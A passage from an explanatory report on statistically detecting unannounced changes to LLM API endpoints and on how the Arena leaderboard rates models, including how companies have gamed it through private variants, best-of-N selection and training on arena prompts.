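| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 years |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 years |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 years |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 years |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 years |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 years |
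| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 years |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 years |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 years |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 years |

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anybody can download the same file. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but those endpoints also changed more often. If we count OpenAI, xAI and Azure as the hosts of closed models, an open model's endpoint changed about once a year, compared with about once in four years for a closed model's. No changes were detected at OpenAI, which fits its 2023 assurance that the models in its API are static, though a threshold of 12 standard deviations would have missed small changes.

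The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed what had happened, so the 37 changes remain suspected.

### Prompts with two near-tied answers

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied.

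Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a prompt makes "red" and "blue" equally likely, at 40% each. After a tiny update, "red" has 40.4% and "blue" 39.6%. At the ordinary temperature of 1, a tester would need about 236,000 answers before the update and as many after it to have a good chance of noticing. But lowering the temperature $T$ exaggerates any difference, because it raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

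$$\frac{q_{\text{red}}}{q_{\text{blue}}} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{red}}}{p_{\text{blue}}}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, the model still answers "red" to the tied prompt half the time before the update. Afterwards the odds of "red" are $(40.4/39.6)^{100}$, or about 7.4 to 1, so it comes up 88% of the time, and about 20 answers from before the update and 20 from after are enough to detect the change. A prompt with one strongly favored answer would not reveal a change this way. If the update moved "red" from 70% to 69% and "blue" from 10% to 11%, the model would answer "red" every time at this temperature, before and after the update.

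Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding creates many of them. This test relies on the same rounding noise that is a nuisance in a graded test.

The tester finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping any that give more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and every later check takes three answers to each. If the model splits evenly between two answers on each prompt, three answers to a prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, and all five prompts will be unanimous about once in 1,000 checks. If an update makes the model always give the same answer to each prompt, all five will be unanimous at every check. Real splits are less even. If each one is 80 to 20, an unchanged model will give five unanimous results about once in 26 checks, which is one reason to wait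 for a shift that lasts.

The method had an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine open models, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-only method had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. The search failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the model's first token wasn't visible. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these occurred because the host, Together AI, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on January 29, according to its public changelog. A developer who didn't read the changelog would have had no notice of the switch.

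### Adding up evidence over time

Border inputs differ from model to model, and a tester may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one fixed prompt set for every endpoint. Each check, or fingerprint, consists of 800 requests for a few tokens each. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers are close together. For each prompt, the test then compares the new cluster of points with the baseline cluster. Shuffling gives a p-value, as it does for logprobs.

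A year of weekly tests at the 5% level has about a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm, according to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026). Leshin and colleagues therefore combine the results using e-values, scores that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The method works like a gambler betting against "no change" at fair odds. In the simplest version, the gambler starts with $1 and stakes the whole pot on each new check. If nothing has changed, the chance that the pot ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. A real change makes the pot grow, and even a weak one will show up eventually.

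The researchers tested the monitor by secretly altering a model on their own server. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next fingerprint. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The monitor raised one alarm per change, but the paper doesn't give the figure a user would most want, the false-alarm rate over months of monitoring.

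| Method | What the tester needs | Size of one check | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | Text | 11,000 texts | About 3 million tokens | Caught a 3% mixture 97% of the time |
| Logprobs | Logprobs from the API | 10 or more one-token requests | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Text, control of temperature, a visible first token | 15 one-token requests | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.90 |
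| Fingerprints | Text | 800 short requests | Not published | Caught four of five kinds of change at once |

### Is a reseller serving the real model?

The same tests can compare two sellers instead of two dates. Many people buy access to models, often at a discount, through relays, which are companies that pass requests on to a provider. A dishonest relay could send some requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) argues that a relay's own history makes a poor baseline because its suppliers and settings change so often, so auditors compare the relay with the official service.

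Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models favour different options. An audit compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with 1,000 stored answers from the official model, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But that average covers 15 dishonest cases for every honest one, so even if the audit detected every substitute, it could still wrongly flag up to 8% of honest relays, compared with the intended 5%.

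A bigger risk for honest relays is that their settings will make them fail the audit. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's model the same but added an instruction to answer in lowercase, or made a similarly modest change, the audit rejected it at least 99% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles this problem for open models. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores how unlikely that model would be to give each of the relay's answers. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that still look odd.

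The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a relay replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. In one of the other three trials, the substitute was the model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform, and the test never detected it.

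Some audits of relays do grade the answers. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on knowledge questions. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. Eleven to 18 days later, they retested 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven had gained or lost a flag. A low score on such an audit suggests that customers are getting worse answers, but it doesn't identify the model behind them.

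### A change is not a decline

Rejecting $H_0$ supports only the weakest of the three claims people make about a decline, which is that the output changed. The test rejects $H_0$ as readily for an improvement as for a fault.

Harmless changes can also set off an alarm. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it gave users no reason to think that the answers were worse. At Chutes, one of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, which was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text. On the day an alarm goes off, a provider can also truthfully deny having replaced the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this as a separate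 problem from substitution, because the provider considers the model to be the same.

DeepInfra is the clearest case of a host that changed constantly without obviously performing badly. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of its Kimi K2 endpoint triggered an alarm, while fingerprints of Moonshot AI's own service never did. In the same month, DeepInfra did well on Moonshot's tool-call test for a version of Kimi K2, with every call in the required form.

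A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a tester making one 15-request check a day would have reached a faulty server about once every eight days, and a single token from it would not have revealed the fault. One-token tests can also miss a model that starts its answers as before but stops sooner.

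### Using an alarm to trigger a graded test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap test often and using its alarms to decide when to pay for a fuller investigation. To find out whether a model has got worse, a tester could run a graded prompt set once as a baseline, then check logprobs or border inputs every hour. If an alarm persisted, the tester would run the same graded tasks again and compare the results task by task.

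Running graded tests only after a change is detected could be much cheaper than running them every day. At MarginLab's prices, fifty graded runs a day cost about $36,000 to $55,000 a year. Detecting a three-point drop takes about 1,700 pairs of runs if a fifth of the outcomes differ, so each round of 1,700 runs would cost $3,400 to $5,100 at the same prices. The logprob study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a typical year would need about one new round, which would then serve as the next baseline.

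This also avoids most of the false reports of a decline that a daily graded test produces. If the tester runs one planned comparison per alarm, a harmless change will look like a significant decline only about one time in 40. The alarm also gives the date of the change, so the tester doesn't have to search the chart for the most dramatic place to divide "before" from "after".

The tester has to record a baseline before the alarm and act quickly after it. Anthropic reversed the Claude Code fault of January 2026 within two days, and a rule that compares 24-hour windows could use up much of that time. A test through the API can't detect faults in a harness, but a new version number can serve as the alarm for those.

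If the alarm sounds but the pass rate holds, the change probably did no serious harm on those tasks, though the graded set could still miss a drop smaller than its minimum detectable effect. If an occasional scheduled run shows a lower pass rate without an alarm, the tester should check the harness, the testing equipment and the sample size before attributing the drop to the model's weights.

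## How does an arena rank models, and can it show that one has changed?

An arena ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers and fitting ratings to their votes. Unlike an ungraded test, it can show whether people like a change. It works well for comparing two versions of a model if it lists them separately, but badly for detecting an unannounced change to a model that keeps the same name, because it pools votes from after the change with a much larger number from before it.

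The best-known arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, since renamed Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticizes the arena, calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative models. On November 22, 2026, Arena's leaderboard for text chat covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### From a prompt to a rating

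A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting for the better model. The site then reveals both names and draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ratings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

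Arena throws out some of these votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4% of votes, and another for very common prompts, which removes about 10%. A third filter drops votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily. A model joins the leaderboard only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*).

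The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one number, $R$. The gap between two models' numbers gives the chance that a voter will prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%.

In the week ending November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. A 24-point gap gives Carbon an expected $1/(1 + 10^{-0.06})$, or 53.4%, of the votes between the two. Arena's own page lists Fable 5.2 at 1502, which raises Carbon's share to 53.6%. So if 1,000 people compared the two models, the leader would win by only about 535 votes to 465.

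To find the ratings, Arena's software starts from the votes and works backwards. For any set of ratings, the formula gives the probability of each vote that people actually cast. The software adjusts all the ratings together until those votes are as probable as possible:

$$\max_R \sum_{v} \log P(\text{winner}_v \text{ beats } \text{loser}_v)$$

A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The method can also compare two models that were never matched against each other, through their shared opponents. Anyone can run the same calculation on the votes that Arena releases, because the company has published the code (LMArena's *Arena-Rank*).

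### What the margins mean

Each rating has a 95% margin of error. Arena used to find it by resampling the votes many times and refitting the ratings, but since July 2025 it has used a formula. For a model in fairly even matches, the standard error after $n$ votes is roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Carbon had 4,262 votes, which gives a margin of about 10 points and matches the published margin. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes, which should give a margin of a little over 2 points, but Arena published 3. Arena gives less weight to votes from common pairings so that they don't dominate the ratings, and this widens the margins.

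Arena reports a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Fable 5.2 was seventh or eighth in November, depending on the copy, but its interval ran from about 1494 to 1512, so it could have been anywhere from third to fifteenth or lower. With a spread this wide, a user who sees a model slip from fourth to eighth has probably learned nothing about that model.

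### The case for arenas

Unlike a fixed prompt set, an arena keeps receiving new prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, emphasised that its prompts were fresh and came from real users. A company can't train its model on prompts that haven't been written yet, and there is no answer key to leak. Popular prompts do recur, so Arena filters them.

The larger advantage is that the votes measure preference directly. The user who complained that GPT-5.6's answers had become broader but shallower could have voted against a shallow answer, and if enough people voted the same way, the model's rating would fall. However, the answers people prefer may not be better.

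Arenas also avoid one of the problems in the 2023 study of GPT-4, where code was marked wrong because of the three backticks above it. A voter reading that code in a chat window would not have penalized it for the backticks. Voters are more likely to reward formatting that adds nothing.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove that advantage with a correction called style control. They measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the measure of difference is

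$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, with a $z$ of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a $z$ of 0.33. The correction then adds the features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s)/400}}$$

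The software fits each weight $\gamma_s$ at the same time as the ratings. If voters tend to choose the longer answer regardless of which models wrote the answers, the weight for length accounts for that tendency, and a model no longer gets a higher rating for being long-winded.

Length had a much larger effect than the other three features. With style control, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Style control still changed rankings a year or so later. In a copy of the June 2025 board in Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), one xAI model ranked third on the raw votes and eighth with style control.

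The correction can be too large. An answer may be longer because it shows the reasoning that makes it right, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't distinguish this from padding. They proposed randomised trials to tell the two apart.

Arena publishes its text ratings both with and without the correction, which helps in detecting a change. Suppose a provider tells its model to write shorter answers, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in April 2026. If only the uncorrected rating falls, voters probably just preferred the longer answers. If both ratings fall, the answers have probably lost something besides length.

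### Thirty points disappear into 70,000 votes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model stays the same, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Arena did not always make this assumption. Until December 2023 it used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, which change after every game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

Elo ratings give more weight to recent games, so they follow a player who improves or declines. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings because the Elo ratings had varied too much and most of its models were static. A larger $K$ makes an Elo rating respond faster to a real change but also increases its random variation. With a $K$ of 4, a rating would reflect 90% of a real change within about 400 votes, but the rating of an unchanged model would fluctuate with a standard deviation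 of about 19 points. Bradley–Terry ratings are much steadier, but they respond to a change very slowly.

Suppose a model has a rating of 1500 after 70,000 votes. Its provider makes a silent change that lowers its true rating to 1470, and people cast another 7,000 votes. The pooled rating is then roughly

$$\frac{70{,}000 \times 1500 + 7{,}000 \times 1470}{77{,}000} \approx 1497$$

A real fall of 30 points appears as a published fall of less than 3, which is within the usual margin of error for a model with that many votes. Arena's weighting could make the published fall somewhat larger or smaller, depending on which opponents the model met.

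A fall would be much easier to detect if the new votes could be separated from the old. The table shows how many new votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall, if the old rating is known exactly. The times in weeks are based on Opus 4.6 at high effort, which had 72,099 votes in early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜*, and gained about 1,100 a week over the next eleven weeks.

| True fall in rating | Wins against an equal opponent | Fall in the pooled rating after 7,000 more votes | New votes needed, counted separately | Time at 1,100 votes a week |
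|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% → 49.3% | 0.5 points | 37,900 | 34 weeks |
| 10 points | 50% → 48.6% | 0.9 points | 9,500 | 9 weeks |
| 20 points | 50% → 47.1% | 1.8 points | 2,400 | 2 weeks |
| 30 points | 50% → 45.7% | 2.7 points | 1,050 | 1 week |

If the old rating also comes from a sample of the same size, each side needs twice as many votes.

A ten-point loss matters, because a fault that made a model lose every vote on 3% of prompts, without affecting the rest, would lower its score by about that much. A fault that affected 0.8% of prompts, the share of Claude requests that Anthropic first misrouted in August 2025, would lower the score by less than three points even if it ruined every affected answer. A fault that lasted four days would affect only about 600 votes, which would give a margin of error of 27 points.

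Arena also covers only some of the products people use. The developer mayerwin, who made a chart of Arena's ratings, points out that the votes mostly concern models served through an API, not the companies' own apps. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 never reached the API, so voters on the text board could not have noticed them. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company may also choose its model's system prompt. Arena's coding boards now list some models separately when they run in OpenAI's Codex harness.

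### When Arena separates the versions

Arena's published rules weight votes by how often models appear, but not by how old the votes are. Arena mainly avoids mixing votes for two models by giving each known version its own entry. It lists dated snapshots separately, and in 2025 it created separate entries for an image model, Seedream 4, that ran on two different companies' servers. Arena can start a new entry when a provider announces an update, but if the provider doesn't announce it, the votes for both versions go into one rating.

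Arena had combined the votes for the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, the same two that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested, which hid a substantial difference between them. When LMSYS separated the snapshots in December 2023, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. That 49-point gap means voters would prefer the March version about 57% of the time. The two snapshots of GPT-3.5 were almost level, with the June one slightly ahead.

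LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Voters might really have preferred the March version. Arena had retired that version when the June one replaced it, so the two had collected their votes in different months, and the voters or their prompts might have changed. The March version had also never faced the models that joined after July.

To find out, LMSYS put the March version back and paired it with newer models, including its successor. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. With that many votes, the margin of error is about 21 points, so this is fairly good evidence that the change of season did not cause the whole gap. On the November 2026 board, the March version still ranks above the June version, at 307th to 318th.

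This result supports the 2023 complaints better than the prime-number test did. On average, voters liked the new GPT-4 less, though the votes don't show why. But LMSYS could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had announced the update and kept the old snapshot available to run alongside the new one.

Arena can also discard old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on four of its boards using only votes from July 1 onwards. It could do the same after any suspected change, but it would need to know the date, which an hourly check of logprobs or border inputs could provide. If the check detected a change, Arena could start a new entry for the model, and about two weeks of votes would usually be enough to detect a fall of 20 points.

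Outsiders have fewer options, since Arena releases its individual votes only in occasional batches. One batch covered 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 (LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*). Gemini 2.5 Pro's margin of error in that data was 6.5 points. An outsider who compared the earlier half of its votes with the later half could expect to detect a fall of about 18 points, but only after LMArena had released the data.

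### Do better rivals push a rating down?

*Arena AI Model ELO History*, by mayerwin, charts each company's highest-rated model over time to test the feeling that models get worse after launch. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that an old model's rating will fall even if the model hasn't changed, because better models arrive and beat it. One of them, eis, called this mathematically guaranteed.

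When a stronger model joins, the old model's share of wins is guaranteed to fall, but its rating is not. If a model rated 1500 meets a newcomer rated 1560, the formula predicts that the older model will win 41% of the votes, and as long as it does, its rating stays at 1500. Another commenter noticed that the other models' ratings did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the chart in June 2025.

Ratings can still drift because of how the scale is set. Adding 100 points to every model would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. In LMArena's demonstration of its code, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points, while the leader of the public board in June 2025, also from Google, had 1478. According to one commenter, Arena fixes its scale by keeping Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1114. If Arena fixed the average of all models instead, each strong new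 model would lower the others' ratings.

Changes in the prompts are harder to deal with, because a single score can't show that a model is good at some things and poor at others. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. The new battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Their votes also have two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model gave the earlier answers in the chat. Arena corrects for both biases, but a model that handles long conversations badly could still lose points without having changed.

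*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that retiring models makes this worse. A retired model's results all come from older prompts, while the models still in the arena are also tested on new ones.

A small drop in a model's arena rating can hide a larger drop in its recent results. Between early September and late November 2026, the rating of Opus 4.6 at high effort fell from 1505 to 1503. If the new votes were simply pooled with the old ones, the new votes must have averaged about 1491 (between 1485 and 1498, allowing for rounding), which is about 14 points below the September rating.

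That doesn't mean Anthropic changed the model. By the same calculation, Fable 5's new votes were about 7 points below its old rating, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 barely moved and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gained. Voters may have come to like Anthropic's style less, the prompts may have shifted, or Arena's weighting, which this calculation ignores, may have had an effect. The calculation needs a control, such as an open model with fixed weights that was compared with the same opponents on the same prompts in the same weeks. The published ratings don't provide one.

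### Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2

The arena and graded tests can also rank models differently. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many graded benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores 155.6, with an interval from 152.3 to 163.1. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 4.6 was more than three times Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.

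In IT之家's copy of the arena's text board that month, Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 both had 1503 points, while Arena's own page had Opus 4.6 one point ahead. Chance can't explain the disagreement. Fable 5.2 had only 5,216 votes, but the true gap is still unlikely to be more than about 10 points in either direction, so voters would choose Fable 5.2 over Opus 4.6 between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time.

Part of the explanation could be that most of the votes for Opus 4.6 came before Fable 5.2 existed. But if Opus 4.6's rating in recent votes really averaged about 1491, Fable 5.2 would still lead the current Opus 4.6 by only about 12 points, enough to win 52% of votes between the two.

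Epoch's index may also exaggerate the progress. Companies may train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, or even on the test prompts themselves, and gain less at everything else. Or Fable 5.2 may be more capable but no more pleasant to read. Arena tested Opus 4.6 at high effort and Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, but this should have helped Fable 5.2.

I think this is mainly because most chat prompts are too easy to separate the two models. If both can write a good cover letter, voters will choose between them on tone or at random. Arena classes only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level, and it found that these prompts separate models more sharply.

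Arena's other boards support this. On its web development board, where people judge working websites, Fable 5.2 was first in November with 1824 points. Opus 4.6 had joined Arena's coding boards in February, but by early September it was outside the top ten for web development, where tenth place had 1625 points. If it was still listed, it was probably about 200 points or more behind Fable 5.2, which means voters would prefer Fable 5.2's websites at least three times out of four. Fable 5.2 also had a clear lead on the agent board, which uses signs of success or frustration in real working sessions rather than votes alone.

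Harder subjects may not be enough, however. Opus 4.6 scored 1552 and Fable 5 scored 1551 on the coding prompts in September's chat battles, but only Fable 5 was in the top ten for web development. Voters can spot a broken website much more easily than a mistake in a page of code.

The choice of board matters a great deal when looking for a decline. If Anthropic had silently replaced Fable 5.2 with Opus 4.6 in November, the text board would probably have shown no drop, but a few dozen new votes on the web development board would have revealed the change if somebody had counted them separately from the older ones.

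## Can an arena ranking be gamed?

An arena ranking can be gamed without fake votes. In the best-known case, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people had voted for a different version from the one Meta released.

The entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model. They later noticed that the public model lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena, as Arena was then called, released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version as a separate entry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to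 appeal to human preferences.

Nothing suggests that the votes were dishonest. People liked the experimental model's answers, and its rating reflected that correctly, but the rating didn't apply to the model that Meta's users got.

A rating applies only to the exact weights, system prompt and settings that were tested. Someone who chose Maverick for its rank and then downloaded the public version could easily have reported that the model had got worse when it had never changed. A tester who uses a rating as a baseline should therefore record the entry's full name and reasoning effort, and check that they match the product being tested.

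Arena now requires a company that publicly previews a model on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the board until it can be retested. Outsiders could use the ungraded tests that auditors run on relays to check for a mismatch, though a different system prompt would also produce one.

### Twenty-seven private entries

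Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names. Visitors vote on them without learning who made them, and Arena reports the results privately to the company, which can withdraw a model or release a different one. Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some companies were using this option heavily.

Its lead author, Shivalika Singh, works at Cohere, whose models compete in the arena. One of the 12 co-authors is Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the critique of the 2023 GPT-4 study. The team disclosed that it started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its rivals.

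Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Those records left out the private entries, so the researchers collected another 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 to find them, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private entries on the main board to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the board for models that read images.

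A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence of its origin. Some of LMArena's own experimental entries identified themselves as ChatGPT. One of the entries attributed to Meta named its maker 73 times, but two others did so only once. The count of Meta entries could therefore be slightly off, but LMArena did not dispute it in its reply to the paper. LMArena said in its second-anniversary post that it had run more than 300 pre-release tests in total.

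### What a company gains by picking the best of 27

Suppose a company enters $N$ identical copies of a model. Each copy's measured rating is the true rating plus some random error. If the company keeps only the highest, it should expect to see

$$E[\text{highest rating}] = R + c_N \times SE$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. After 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of ten identical copies will look about 10 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 13 points better.

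This gain is pure luck, but real variants are not identical. If their true ratings also differ, with a standard deviation of $s$, picking the highest measured rating will tend to find a variant that voters really do prefer. The expected gain then has two parts:

$$\text{luck} = c_N\,\frac{SE^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + SE^2}} \qquad \text{real gain} = c_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + SE^2}}$$

The table assumes 3,000 votes for each variant and, for the last two columns, a spread of 20 points.

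| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equal | Luck, if they differ | Real gain, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 1 point | 11 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 3 points | 29 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 4 points | 38 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 4 points | 43 points |

The more the variants differ in quality, the less the winner's score depends on luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain "bias", which is a reasonable complaint about fairness, because a rival that enters only one model can't pick the best of several. In one of its simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. But most of the gain in the last column is a real improvement for users, provided the company releases the variant that won.

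LMArena made the same distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the effect of luck at around 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, and argued that any larger gain had to come from a better model. Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives 17.7 points, because it uses an approximation that overestimates the effect. The standard calculation gives 14, so the two sides differed little on the effect of luck.

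They disagreed much more about the total gain. The paper claims about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena correctly objected that both figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The first would require a spread of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Neither side published the actual spread among one company's variants, so the real gain remains unknown.

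In an experiment on the live arena, Cohere entered two identical copies of a small image-reading model. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. The margin on the difference was about 30 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. But Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies to show that a company could pick the luckier score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap is just outside its margin of about 34 points, so the versions probably did differ, but one pair is weak evidence about Meta's 27.

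LMArena pointed out that new votes soon remove the excess in a rating that was inflated by luck. If the 3,000 pre-release votes stay in the pool, an excess of 13 points falls to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. On a chart, this would look just like a model getting worse after launch, and it could easily mislead somebody who takes a launch-week rating as the baseline. It can't explain the recent slide of Claude Opus 4.6, whose September rating already rested on more than 72,000 votes.

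### More battles for some, retirement for others

Companies also differed in how often voters saw their models. By the paper's estimate, Google's models received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, one model from each of the two companies appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles. The busiest model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, appeared in 3.4%.

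LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. The policy LMArena (2025) published in May gave a new model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model a weight of 3, instead of the usual 1. Extra battles narrow a rating's margin of error without raising the rating. They also give the model's developer more prompts and answers to learn from, which is a commercial advantage even if the ratings are accurate.

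LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the open models' share, giving 40.9% instead. Most of the difference comes from whether open-weight models are counted. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included.

Retired models are a separate problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a smaller gap than the paper's wording suggests.

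Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers gradually changed the mix of tasks. One model usually lost to a rival on the first kind and usually beat it on the second. When they retired that model halfway through, all four ended up in the wrong order. The win rates were invented, so the simulation doesn't show how much retirement distorted the real board.

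### Training on the arena's prompts

A company with many arena prompts could train its models to do well on similar prompts. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

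| Share of arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

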